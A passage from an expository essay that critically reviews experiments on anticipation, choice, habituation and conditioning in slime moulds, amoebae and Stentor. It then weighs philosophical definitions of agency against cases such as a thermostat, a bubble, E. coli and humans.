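The anticipation experiments come closer to what people would call expectation. Tetsu Saigusa, Nakagaki and colleagues (2008) exposed *Physarum* at regular intervals, such as once an hour, to short bouts of cold, dry air, which make it crawl more slowly. After three bouts, cells slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the researchers had left it out. They went back to crawling normally when no more bouts came, but a single new bout as much as six hours later brought the timed slowing back.

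So the cell stores an interval, but it needn't represent a future event to do so. Its body contains many oscillators, and a regular disturbance can leave an oscillating system running at the same period for some time after the disturbance ends. *Cognition without neurons* (2025) describes a 2009 model that reproduced this kind of learning with a simple electrical circuit. A coil and a capacitor made the circuit oscillate, and a memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, provided the memory. Nobody has shown that *Physarum* uses its own oscillations in this way, though Reid thinks it possible.

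*Amoeba proteus* has no veins and no such rhythmic contractions. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, kept 21 of these amoebae in darkness and exposed each to four pulses of blue light, which nearly stops the streaming of material inside the cell. The pulses lasted 10 or 20 seconds, with dark gaps of 60 to 100 seconds between them. The researchers then left the light off and kept measuring.

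When the fifth pulse would have come, median streaming speed fell from about 23 to 16 micrometres a second, then recovered. It did not fall significantly when the next two pulses would have come. Slowing was about equally common whatever the length of the dark gap, which is evidence against the slowing being a fixed after-effect of the last pulse.

Mueller and colleagues also counted individual cells, and 19 of the 21 slowed by more than 20% at the first missing pulse. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test compares a cell's slowest three seconds in one period with its typical speed in the period before, and cells often pass it even when undisturbed. In the published figures for each cell, five of the 21 passed in one undisturbed stretch before any light, and eight in another. Nineteen is still far more than eight, but the sample is small, the people measuring the speeds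 could not be blinded, and the effect lasted for one missed pulse. The experiment needs repeating, preferably alongside cells that get the same number of pulses at irregular times.

### Choosing between foods

*Physarum* avoids light, so experimenters can make it trade safety against food. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found that it chose weak food in the dark over richer food in bright light, unless the lit food was at least five times as concentrated. Audrey Dussutour and colleagues offered it 11 foods with different ratios of protein to carbohydrate, none of which matched the ratio it does best on. It spread itself over several foods so that the combination came close to that ratio.

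Slime moulds don't always choose as if each option had a fixed value, although the behaviour above looks like that of a system with a utility function. Latty and Beekman (2011) balanced two options, one with better food and the other with less light, so that the slime moulds showed no preference between them. When they added a third, worse option, the slime moulds began to prefer one of the original two. If a utility function gave each option a fixed value, the first two would have stayed equal when the third was added. A utility function could still fit these choices if an option's value depended on which other options were available, but it would then predict much less.

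People and other animals make the same mistake. *Physarum* makes it without a brain, which is where psychologists have usually looked for the cause. A plausible cause in *Physarum* is that each piece of food alters the flow through the whole cell, so the cell's attraction to one piece depends on the others, but the choice experiment doesn't establish this.

Reid and colleagues (2016) studied choice over time with a version of the two-armed bandit problem. In the standard problem, a gambler has to divide her coins between trying two slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the one that seems better. The researchers placed *Physarum* between two strips of agar with different amounts of food along them. The cell extended into both strips and eventually stopped exploring one.

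They then compared its behaviour with ten possible rules. The simplest was to keep going in the same direction. The most demanding was the Gittins index, the only provably optimal rule for this problem, which takes into account the future value of what the gambler might learn. The rule that fitted best was between these two in complexity. Under this rule, the chance of extending into a strip is proportional to the number of food patches found there so far. After four patches on the left and two on the right, the cell would push left with a probability of two-thirds. This rule does nearly as well as the optimal one, and the cell can follow it without a central tally if finding food makes the part that found it more active.

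An observer who saw only how much the slime mould ate might well have concluded that it used the optimal strategy. The researchers could distinguish that strategy from others because they compared several and varied the conditions enough that each would lead to different behaviour.

### Getting used to bitterness

Biologists often call habituation the simplest kind of learning. It is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus, as when someone stops noticing a ticking clock. Tiredness or a dulled sense organ can produce the same decline, so experimenters have to rule those out.

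Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made *Physarum* cross an agar bridge to reach food. The bridge contained quinine, a bitter substance that repels *Physarum*. The cells held back at first, but less so over five days. Cells habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not merely become tired or generally less sensitive.

Slime moulds may habituate to a repellent simply by absorbing it. Aurèle Boussard and colleagues found that cells habituated to salt had absorbed large amounts of it, which then circulated inside them. This would also explain why, in an experiment by Vogel and Dussutour, an untrained cell that fused with a habituated one crossed the bridge as readily as if it had been trained. Reid objects to describing this as one slime mould acquiring another's learned behaviour, because after fusion there is only one cell, with mixed contents.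 Smith-Ferguson and colleagues later found that their slime moulds, unlike the habituated cells, avoided salt more after repeated exposure. They suggest that more salt may have built up in their cells than in the earlier ones.

If the absorbed salt is the memory, *Physarum* still changes its behaviour as a result of experience, which is enough for many definitions of learning. But we could learn little from this case about how learning works in brains, or in anything else that doesn't absorb the substance it is learning about.

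### Conditioning an amoeba

In associative learning, an organism learns to connect two stimuli. Pavlov's dogs heard a signal before being fed and began to salivate at the signal alone. Psychologists call the signal the conditioned stimulus and the food the unconditioned stimulus. For most of the last century, biologists thought single cells could habituate but couldn't learn associations.

In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) tested whether *Amoeba proteus* could be conditioned. In an electric field with no other stimulus, these amoebae crawl to the negative electrode (the cathode), as all 50 that the team tested did. They are also attracted to nFMLP, a small molecule released by the bacteria they eat. The team put nFMLP at the positive electrode (the anode), so that the chemical and the field drew the amoebae in opposite directions,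 and watched 180 amoebae for half an hour. Of these, 53% went to the anode.

The researchers took 85 of the amoebae that had gone to the anode, rested them for five minutes, and put them in a clean chamber with the electric field but no nFMLP. Of these, 82% moved towards the anode. When the team later swapped the electrodes, 58% of a group of 50 still moved towards the anode on its new side, so they weren't just continuing in the same direction or returning to a place. Among cells that stopped favouring the anode during the tests, the behaviour lasted 44 minutes on average. A related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*, gave similar results.

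The team retested only cells that had already gone to the anode, so on these percentages fewer than half of the original 180 would have acquired the new behaviour. But this selection can't fully explain the result, because untrained cells never showed a lasting preference for the anode. Neither did 50 cells exposed to nFMLP for half an hour without the field, or 25 exposed to the field twice without nFMLP, so the combination evidently had some effect.

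De la Fuente and colleagues say that the amoebae seem to associate the anode with food. They also offer another explanation, that nFMLP may cause some cells to temporarily reverse their response to an electric field. Such cells would have learned nothing about where food is. Researchers could test between the two explanations by exposing amoebae to the field with nFMLP spread evenly through the chamber. If those cells also went to the anode afterwards, association would not be the cause. The team concedes that the full set of controls for classical conditioning is still missing, so they can't strictly claim to have shown it.

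### The older evidence and the quarrel over it

Early in the twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings repeatedly irritated *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to surfaces in ponds. The cell bent away, then reversed the beating of its hair-like cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Later researchers couldn't reproduce this, and most experts dismissed it. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) point out that those researchers had used a different species of *Stentor*, and that a 2019 study of *S. roeseli* confirmed what Jennings saw.

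In the 1950s, the American psychologist Beatrice Gelber studied *Paramecium aurelia*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. She repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of the cells, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. When she then lowered a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before the training. This did not happen with untrained cells or with cells that had met the wire just as often without bacteria. The effect could last for hours.

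Donald Jensen, another psychologist, thought the cells were gathering to feed on bacteria that had come off the wire and stayed in the water near it. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but it disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously after the last training trial, which seemed to support Jensen's explanation.

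Gershman and colleagues instead suggest that the wire no longer predicted food, because stirring had spread bacteria throughout the dish. Animals likewise stop responding to a signal if food turns up just as often without it. This is possible, but the comparison is a stretch, because in those animal experiments food or shock comes without the signal many times during training, whereas Katz and Deterline stirred once, after training had ended. Leftover food still seems the simpler explanation. However, nobody checked how vigorous stirring affects *Paramecium* in general. James McConnell, who studied learning in flatworms, pointed out that a rat might not run its maze after a thorough shaking either.

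Gelber never quite ruled out her critics' explanation, although they never refuted her, so Gershman and colleagues' conclusion that she "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning seems too strong.

Other old experiments gave mixed results. *Paramecium* in an upright tube escaped through the bottom faster and faster, which looked as if they had learned that swimming down let them out. But in 1994 Hinkle and Wood tested *Stentor* in such a tube and found that the cells swam down more often even when the exit was at the top. A 1979 study by Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, which paired a vibration with an electric shock, is stronger evidence of learning. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the study didn't exclude sensitisation, in which a strong stimulus makes an organism react more to everything. But the study also gave other cells vibrations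 and shocks at random, and Gershman and colleagues report that the learned avoidance disappeared in those cells.

The age of a study is itself a reason for caution. In 2026, *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reported attempts to condition flatworms, first with methods like those of McConnell's time and then with newer ones. Both failed, even though flatworms, unlike amoebas and slime moulds, have brains.

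### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best recent work is on *Stentor coeruleus*, a relative of Jennings's species that can reach a millimetre or more and contracts into a ball when jolted. If harmless jolts continue, it stops contracting. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* followed 1,200 cells through two series of 60 taps, with a rest of one to five hours in between. During the rest, the cells largely regained their tendency to contract, yet they stopped responding sooner in the second series, a pattern also seen in animals. Some change in the cell must therefore outlast the habituation itself, and a single fading chemical signal would not easily explain that.

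Researchers have also begun to find out how *Stentor* learns. UCSF (2026), the university where the team is based, says that it uses molecular machinery like that of neurons. But the team's paper, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), reports that drugs that block the making of new proteins speed up habituation in *Stentor*. The drugs have the reverse effect in animals, so having similar machinery evidently doesn't mean that *Stentor* and animals learn in the same way.

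Associative learning remains harder to establish, and *Self-organization, Memory and Learning*, a 2025 review, still described conditioning in single cells as a matter of debate. In 2026 Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman released an experiment on *Stentor coeruleus* that may change this. Refractor reported that they gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. According to the Russian news site Rambler, over ten pairs the cells contracted at the weak tap more and more often at first, then less and less. Cells that received only weak taps showed no such rise.

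The rise would be expected if the cells had learned that a weak tap predicts a strong one, and habituation had then reduced the response. Sensitisation could also produce it, since a series of strong taps might make a cell react more to any tap. Comparison with cells given only weak taps doesn't rule this out, because those cells never received a strong tap. The decisive comparison is with cells that receive the same number of weak and strong taps, but at unrelated times. Gershman, who had firmly defended Gelber in 2021, told Refractor that earlier evidence from single cells was "controversial" and that he hadn't known whether the experiment would work.

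Part of the difficulty is that psychologists designed these tests for rats and pigeons. Whether they carry over straightforwardly to microorganisms is unresolved, according to the notice for a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh on McGivernLab's *Events* page. A dog can hear a bell without the sound physically changing it in any way that affects its appetite. Electric fields, temperature and knocks act on a cell's whole body at once, so they are seldom neutral signals. The one published claim of associative learning in *Physarum* has this problem. Shirakawa and colleagues paired food with cold, and trained cells then moved towards the cold, but cold changes a slime mould's metabolism, speed and senses, and the cells may simply have got used to it.

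### Where the evidence stands

Well established:

- *Physarum* prunes its network towards short routes between food sources, and flow through the tubes is enough to explain how.
- *Physarum* weighs food against light, and its preference between two options can change when a third appears.
- Its slime trails help it to find its way in simple surroundings and can hold it back in complicated ones.
- *Dictyostelium* can find the open route through a maze by breaking down attractant.
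- *Stentor* habituates to taps and does so faster the second time.

Contested:

- Whether any single cell learns by association. *Paramecium*, *Amoeba proteus* and *Stentor coeruleus* are the main candidates.
- Whether *Amoeba proteus* anticipates regular events, which rests on one small study.
- What repeated exposure to salt does to *Physarum*, and whether a cell full of salt has learned anything.

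Never shown:

- Associative learning in *Physarum* that lacks a simpler explanation. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues suspect that several laboratories have tried to find it in various organisms without a nervous system, failed, and not published.
- A slime mould learning a maze. According to Reid, no experimenter has put the same individual through the same maze twice to see whether it improves.
- An amoeba or slime mould choosing between actions by working out beforehand what each would lead to. In all these experiments, the cell responds to something that is touching it now or has already changed it.

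## Whether a single cell counts as an agent

Whether an amoeba is an agent depends so heavily on the definition of agency that another maze experiment would not settle it. We can compare definitions by checking which things they count as agents. Five cases distinguish them fairly well: a room thermostat, a bubble of vapour in boiling water, *E. coli*, *Amoeba proteus* and an adult human.

A bacterium and a bubble in a pan of boiling water both wobble about, grow and divide, and both drift towards something, the bacterium towards sugar and the bubble towards the surface. This comparison comes from an argument on LessWrong. Anyone who thinks that only the bacterium is pursuing something ought to be able to name the difference.

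### Minimal and maximal agents

The philosopher Samir Okasha arranges existing concepts of agency between two extremes. At the minimal extreme, *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) says, an agent is any source of action whose motive force is internal. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the idea with a rat. If the rat moves its paw towards a lever, it has done something, but if a scientist moves the paw, something has happened to the rat. Bacteria and beating hearts are agents in this sense. A thermostat probably is too, since its own parts throw the switch. A bubble in water probably isn't, because it rises only when heavier water pushes it up.

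The most demanding definitions of agency require an action to express a prior intention, so an agent needs beliefs, desires and some ability to work out what to do. Some researchers think only humans qualify, and others think many vertebrates do. Okasha expects everyone to agree that bacteria don't, although a few biologists credit them with simple mental states.

Two other concepts of agency lie in between. AI researchers commonly call anything an agent if it senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. This definition includes thermostats, nearly every organism and the individual cells of an animal's body, so it doesn't help biologists who want to use agency to distinguish whole organisms from their parts. Economists call something an agent if its choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function. A slime mould whose preference between two foods changes when a third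 is added fails the simplest version of this test, as do the many people who behave in the same way.

### Getting to the same place

Some philosophers of biology define goal-directedness by the shape of a system's behaviour, without looking inside it. A system is goal-directed, on this view, if it shows persistence and plasticity. Persistence means that it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity that it reaches the same end from many starting points. (Most biologists use "plasticity" for something different, an organism's ability to develop or behave differently in different conditions.)

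*The ground of optimization* gives a similar definition for physical systems in general. An optimising system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system has to include both whatever does the optimising and whatever changes, so a thermostat is only part of an optimising system that also includes the heater and the room.

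All five cases pass this kind of test. The bubble will rise from anywhere on the bottom of the pan, and will keep rising after somebody stirs the water. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne give more damaging examples in *Biological agency*. Animals and plants tend towards death from almost any starting point, and still do after recovering from many disturbances. Most living things also tend to end up in contact with the ground. Nobody thinks these outcomes are the organisms' goals, so persistence and plasticity can't be enough to make an outcome a goal.

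William James suggested a better test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Air bubbles rise through a pail of water until they reach the surface. If an upturned jar full of water blocks their way, they rise to the top of the jar and stay there, even though a short trip down and around the rim would free them. A frog in the same position searches until it finds the rim.

*E. coli* does rather well on James's test for so simple a cell. Its runs and tumbles tend to hold it wherever attractant is most concentrated, even in a dead end, but they are random enough that it will eventually wander out. *Physarum* escapes a U-shaped trap more efficiently by avoiding its own slime. A thermostat has only one way to reach its set temperature, so if the heater breaks, it keeps switching on the broken heater. James's test therefore separates the bacterium from the bubble, but it measures the range of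 means a system has for reaching the same end, which clearly comes in degrees.

### When it pays to assume goals

Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and gives an observer something that simpler methods wouldn't. He uses a lectern as an example that fails the second condition. One could describe it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description fits everything the lectern does, but an observer can predict that it will stay put without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

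As with the lectern, saying that the bubble "wants to reach the surface" adds nothing to saying that it is lighter than water. Dennett was willing to attribute very few beliefs and only one or two desires to thermostats. *E. coli* has a better claim, because Nakamura and Kobayashi's description of the cell as a utility maximiser led to predictions about its tumbling that the description of it as a feedback controller did not. Biologists also use the stance to think about evolution. They might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows that it won't survive and doesn't want to waste milk on it. This is a quick way of stating what natural selection favoured, and it would work even if the rat knew none of this.

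*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, suggests that agency is often just an observer's inability to explain and predict something. A video game character seems less like an agent once a player has learned its routine, and people would seem like automata to a being that could predict them perfectly. On this view, *E. coli* would become less of an agent as biologists learned more about its receptors. The view also seems to contradict the forum's own definition, under which a being has more agency if its goals make it *easier* to predict. Dennett's account allows for both ideas, because a chess player whose moves are hopeless to predict from her neurons can still be easy to predict from her goal of winning, as when she has the chance to take an undefended queen.

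### Systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde define agents by their organisation and say an agent must meet three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them, and whether a heater is part of a thermostat depends on the observer. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemistry keeps rebuilding the cell, including the membrane that encloses it.

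Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is surely doing something although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of cause and effect don't capture it either, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move through the air in much the same way. They settle for a weaker condition. Let *S* be the state of the system and *E* the state of its surroundings, and let *Q* stand for the conditions under which each affects the other:

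d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*, *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*, *Q*)

Nothing in these two equations makes one side the agent. The asymmetry comes from a third, in which *p* is one or more of the conditions in *Q*:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

For a limited time, a system's own state changes how it interacts with its surroundings. A diver uses her leg muscles to push off a rock, and gravity then pulls her down. Similarly, when *E. coli* tumbles, it changes which chemical concentrations it will encounter next.

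Normativity means that an activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. The tremors of Parkinson's disease don't meet this condition because they aren't aimed at anything, although they come from the person who has them. A planet's motion doesn't either, because a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. But a cell falls apart unless it keeps taking in matter and energy, so some conditions are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. A thermostat doesn't depend on the room being at 20 degrees in this way, so that standard is the householder's. Meeting its own standard isn't enough to make a system an agent, because something else may do the acting, as when a mother cat warms her kitten.

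Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a bacterium is an agent. But their example is a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, and much of *E. coli*'s does not. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Its receptors respond to a molecule's shape, and the cell would follow a useless molecule even while it starved. Someone could reply that swimming up gradients usually feeds the cell, and that the link to survival needn't be any closer. But that link depends largely on natural selection having matched the receptors to nutritious molecules in the past, which makes the standard less the cell's own than the definition seems to require.

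The definition doesn't restrict agency to living things, so an artificial system could qualify if it maintained itself in the right way. It also allows agents to differ from one another. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces a path from self-sustaining protocells, which are simple precursors of cells, to human autonomy. Barandiaran argues that such systems support a distinctive kind of causation, in which actions and goals take the place of events and equilibria.

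Fermín Fulda, another philosopher of biology, rejects the assumption that a bacterium must be either a thinker or a mere mechanism. On Fulda's ecological account, an agent responds to its surroundings as affordances, meaning opportunities or obstacles in relation to its goals and abilities. For example, a twig is an affordance for a sparrow, which can perch on it, but not for *E. coli*. Responding to affordances doesn't require beliefs, so cells can qualify as agents. A thermostat presumably can't, because it has only one switch and its goal is set by someone else.

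In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes two requirements for any scientific account of agency, "causal-location and explanatory indispensability". Roughly, the account has to show where agency fits among ordinary causes, and that agency explains something biologists couldn't explain without it. Self-maintenance meets the first requirement fairly well, but critics of biological agency concentrate on the second.

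### Deliberation

Other definitions require an agent to consider what it might do. In the scheme behind *Deliberation Everywhere*, a LessWrong post of worked examples, a system deliberates if it generates candidate proposals, promotes some of them over others, and acts on the result. A system with only one candidate, such as a bubble or a rock, reacts rather than deliberates.

The scheme's author thinks that some bacteria do deliberate in a basic way, because they try out directions and judge each by whether the sugar concentration is rising. On this view, their internal chemistry is a very small world model. This credits *E. coli* with too much. The cell can judge only one direction at a time, by swimming in it, and it loses almost all record of the result within seconds. Someone choosing between two roads on a map, by contrast, compares them before setting off.

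Another participant in the same discussion set a stricter standard for agency, arguing that a bacterium is a product of evolution's optimising and doesn't optimise anything itself, whereas animals plan using internal representations of the world. When asked whether a sea cucumber or a plant would qualify, the participant found the question difficult and suggested testing whether a change in reward can make an organism change its strategy lastingly, even after the reward is gone. *Amoeba proteus* would pass if its apparent conditioning is real. But this is a test of learning, and an organism could learn a new habit without planning.

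Applied to the five cases, the definitions give roughly these answers:

| What makes something an agent | Thermostat | Bubble | *E. coli* | Amoeba | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity with an internal cause | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensing and responding | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choices that fit a stable utility function | Trivially | Trivially | Unclear | Untested | Often not |
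| Persistence and plasticity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs and desires help to predict it | Barely | No | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes |
| Maintaining itself, and acting by its own standard | No | No | Yes, with the doubt about useless attractants | Yes | Yes |
| Responding to affordances | Presumably not | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing options before acting | No | No | No | Never shown | Yes |
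| Acting on intentions | No | No | No | No | Yes |

These definitions give almost the same results for *E. coli* and the amoeba, so they provide no obvious reason to prefer the amoeba as the simplest agent.

### People as the odd case

Under most of these definitions, an adult human is the clear case of an agent, and the question is which simpler organisms also qualify. The philosopher Don Ross reverses this approach in *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), arguing that the concept applies more consistently if the standard agents are simple, goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects. On his view, people are agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are.

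People can be compared to countries because both can lack stable preferences. A country has a foreign policy only as long as its ministries and factions hold to one, and historians often find it hard to say what the country wanted. It is similarly hard to say what a person wants when they resolve on Monday to save money and spend it on Thursday. An insect that follows the same scent all its life doesn't pose this problem, so it is a better example for an economist, who needs a chooser with stable preferences.

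Ross's proposal doesn't quite support using amoebas as models of agency, because it concerns insects, which have brains and can learn a good deal. It also treats some of the most interesting questions about agency, such as how agents revise their goals or settle conflicts between them, as peripheral questions about unusual agents like people. Anyone who wanted a theory of agency to explain those abilities would still have to study people.

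### The continuity claim

Shmi's argument for starting with amoebas depends on the continuity claim, that cells and humans differ only in their degree of agency. Shmi mostly asserts it, but the reasoning behind it is probably something like this:

1. Adult humans are agents.
2. A series of small changes connects single cells to adult humans, both in evolution and in each person's growth from a fertilised egg.
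3. No change in the series is big enough to turn something with no agency at all into an agent.
4. So the cells at the beginning already had some agency.
5. So a cell and a human differ only in how much of it they have.

The second premise is ordinary biology, although living amoebas are our distant cousins, not our ancestors. The third premise has a problem, because a series of small steps can lead from things that clearly lack a property to things that clearly have it, with vague cases in between. For example, a child doesn't become an adult on any single day, but a newborn still isn't slightly adult.

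Shmi defended the claim by arguing that anyone who denies it must think that humans are the only real agents, which is close to thinking that only humans have souls. But agency could instead require a nervous system, learning, or planning, and many animals would meet each of those criteria.

The step from 4 to 5 also assumes that agency is a single quantity. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't think agency is all-or-none, and his colleague Henry Potter proposed developing measures for its different dimensions. If agency has several dimensions, there may be no single answer to how much of it an organism has, because one organism might act on a wider range of information while another has more ways to reach the same end.

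The first cells presumably also arose from simpler chemistry by small steps, so the third premise would extend agency beyond cells to molecules. A commenter asked Shmi why anyone should stop at amoebas and not talk about the agency of electrons. Shmi replied, "Indeed, why not?" and added that the place to start would be wherever agency emerges, whether that was a threshold or a zone. That approach is reasonable, but it allows that agency may have a beginning, which the third premise rules out. And if electrons do have agency, saying that amoebas have it is no longer very informative. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that some philosophers have used the same reasoning to argue for panpsychism, the view that even elementary particles are conscious to some degree.

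Someone who accepts Barandiaran's conditions can say that agency begins with the cell and doesn't extend down to electrons, because an electron doesn't build or repair itself. But they have then accepted that gradual change can produce something new, so they can't use gradual change to rule out a second beginning in more complex organisms.

The commenter who raised electrons thought that agency might emerge only above some threshold of complexity, and that amoebas might fall below it. Such thresholds are common in nature. Water, for example, stays liquid as it cools steadily from ten degrees Celsius to one, then freezes at about zero. So the continuity claim doesn't follow from gradual evolution. But nobody has shown that agency has such a threshold, or where it would be, so the claim could still be true.

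DiFrisco and Gawne make a related point with birds. Flight evolved gradually, but it isn't useful to say that birds' wingless dinosaur ancestors could fly "to a lesser degree". That would just describe the ancestors in terms of what their descendants could do, without explaining how flight evolved. They think it is the same mistake to explain human cognition by calling bacteria slightly cognitive.

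The natural reply is that an animal that didn't fly can still explain flight. Feathers and long forelimbs evolved before flight, and a biologist who ignored the flightless animals that had them would miss most of how flight evolved. In *The wings before the bird*, Dececchi, Larsson and Habib (2016) used mathematical models to test whether flapping could have helped the ancestors of birds run faster, climb slopes or leap into the air. Flapping wouldn't have helped with any of these before Paraves, the group made up of birds and their closest relatives, so early wings must have evolved largely for other reasons.

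This supports DiFrisco and Gawne, because flight did not develop from a lesser form of flying. But it also gives researchers a reason to study amoebas even if the continuity claim is false. A cell's feedback loops and chemical memory might be to agency what feathers were to flight. Researchers would then have to show which parts of the cell had that role, because calling the cell a small agent would not identify them.

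The claim that a single cell is an agent could also be true but not very useful. Dennett thought that a simple thermostat differs only in degree from a system that really represents its world. But he thought the differences were so great that the inner workings of a simple system tell us very little about those of a human being.

### Fodor and the crumpled shirt

The philosopher Jerry Fodor believed that human minds work by manipulating internal representations. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he tried to distinguish organisms that have such representations from those that don't. Critics objected that any reason for attributing representations to people would apply equally to *Paramecium*, the swimming cell that Beatrice Gelber tried to condition, and then to thermostats.

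In Fodor's view, whether a system needs mental representations depends on which properties it can respond to. Some properties, such as temperature, the brightness of light and the concentration of a chemical, figure in laws of nature, and a system needs only a suitable sensor to respond to them. Fodor's example of a property that doesn't figure in laws was being a crumpled shirt. Crumpled shirts come in any colour, size or fabric, and no law covers them as such. Yet a person can pick one up *because* it is a crumpled shirt. To do that, she has to infer what it is from the light reaching her eyes, and Fodor argued that this requires mental representations. *Paramecium* responds only to properties that figure in laws, so on his account it needs none.

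This distinction is about representation, so it matters for agency only if an agent must have beliefs or a world model. In that case, it would put every cell in the same category as the thermostat.

The usual objection to Fodor's criterion is that it is circular. Fodor distinguishes people from *Paramecium* by their ability to respond to properties that figure in no law, such as being a crumpled shirt. But if people reliably iron crumpled shirts, a psychologist could call that regularity a law, and the criterion would no longer separate people from *Paramecium* in this case. To prevent this, Fodor has to exclude laws that hold only because somebody represents the shirt as crumpled. Identifying those laws requires already knowing which systems have representations, which is what the criterion was supposed to determine.

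One could try to defend the distinction by counting only the laws of physics and chemistry. It would then depend on an assumption about which sciences are basic, but it would still identify a real feature of cells. *E. coli* responds to a molecule's shape rather than to whether it is food, so a useless molecule of the right shape can trigger the same response.

### The dispute over biological agency

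Biologists have an older version of this dispute. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* follows the historian Jessica Riskin in tracing it to the seventeenth century, when mechanistic thinking began to spread through science. Some thinkers attributed the activity of living things to a divine engineer and others to the mechanics of their parts, but neither group attributed it to the organism itself.

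In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that agency could fill gaps left by gene-centred explanations. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets, and *E. coli* plainly has this capacity.

DiFrisco and Gawne replied in 2025 that this leaves agency with nothing to explain. Mechanisms already explain how an organism does something, and natural selection explains why it does things that help it survive and reproduce. When a wound heals, cells detect the damage, blood clots, and new tissue grows, all controlled by feedback that selection has shaped. Adding that the organism is trying to heal doesn't help anyone predict when a wound will fail to heal.

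DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone could test whether "the organism as a whole" causes its own behaviour, because an experimenter would have to change the whole without changing any of its parts. *E. coli* can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose is scarce, and some biologists call this a decision. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to call it multistability, meaning that a system has more than one stable state and can move between them. Convection currents in a heated liquid also do this, so if the switch makes the bacterium an agent, the liquid may have to count as one too.

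Philip Ball, the science writer who wrote Quanta's essay on the subject, replied on his website in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He concedes that some defenders of agency have presented it as an alternative to mechanism, and that such a bold claim needs strong evidence. Others, including Ball, think agency is real even though it arises from mechanisms and natural selection. He accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error because they treat the name of a phenomenon as if it were a rival theory. Photosynthesis is also the name of a phenomenon, and nobody asks what it explains beyond light absorption and the movement of electrons.

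Ball also argues that natural selection by itself predicts very little. We can predict from it that foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will chase one today or which way the hare will turn. That is true, but DiFrisco and Gawne never relied on selection alone. They pair it with mechanisms, and one would look at the mechanisms in the hare's brain to find out which way it turns.

The comparison with photosynthesis is better, but biologists can find out whether an organism photosynthesises, and how fast, whereas Ball admits in Quanta that no comparable theory of agency exists yet. His reply suggests that such a theory might cover how an organism sets its immediate goals, ranks them and settles conflicts between them. *Physarum* weighing rich food against bright light would be a convenient place to start.

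The two sides disagree less about degrees than it seems. Ball agrees that it isn't useful to describe the first single cells as multicellular "in groups of 1", the same point made about birds and flight. But he thinks agency is different because it has useful definitions that don't require conscious deliberation. He quotes Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin, for whom agents needn't be conscious or have minds, but must be able to use information to perform tasks, starting with self-preservation. A cell can have a little agency in this sense, though it probably couldn't if agency meant deliberating.

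DiFrisco and Gawne disagree more sharply with Ball about how far to trust the impression that something is an agent. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and most viewers saw characters chasing or helping one another. DiFrisco and Gawne take this as evidence that people see purposes where there are none. Ball answers that the movements did have a purpose, since Heider and Simmel had designed them to tell a story, and that the viewers' only mistake was to attribute that purpose to the shapes.

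That is a good reply about the film. But Ball also says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has a goal when it pursues a bacterium, just as a fox does when it pursues a hare. Phages can't propel themselves and drift at random until they bump into a bacterium. There is no chase to explain, so the example supports DiFrisco and Gawne.

Sultan told Quanta that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood the proposal. She said that there was nothing "supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" about it, that this kind of agency involves no conscious desire or intention, and that researchers can verify it empirically. DiFrisco and Gawne, however, had read the 2022 paper as saying that goal-directed systems need a non-mechanistic explanation. If Sultan means only that organisms regulate themselves through physical processes, DiFrisco and Gawne agree, and the two sides differ mainly over whether "agency"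 is a helpful word for it.

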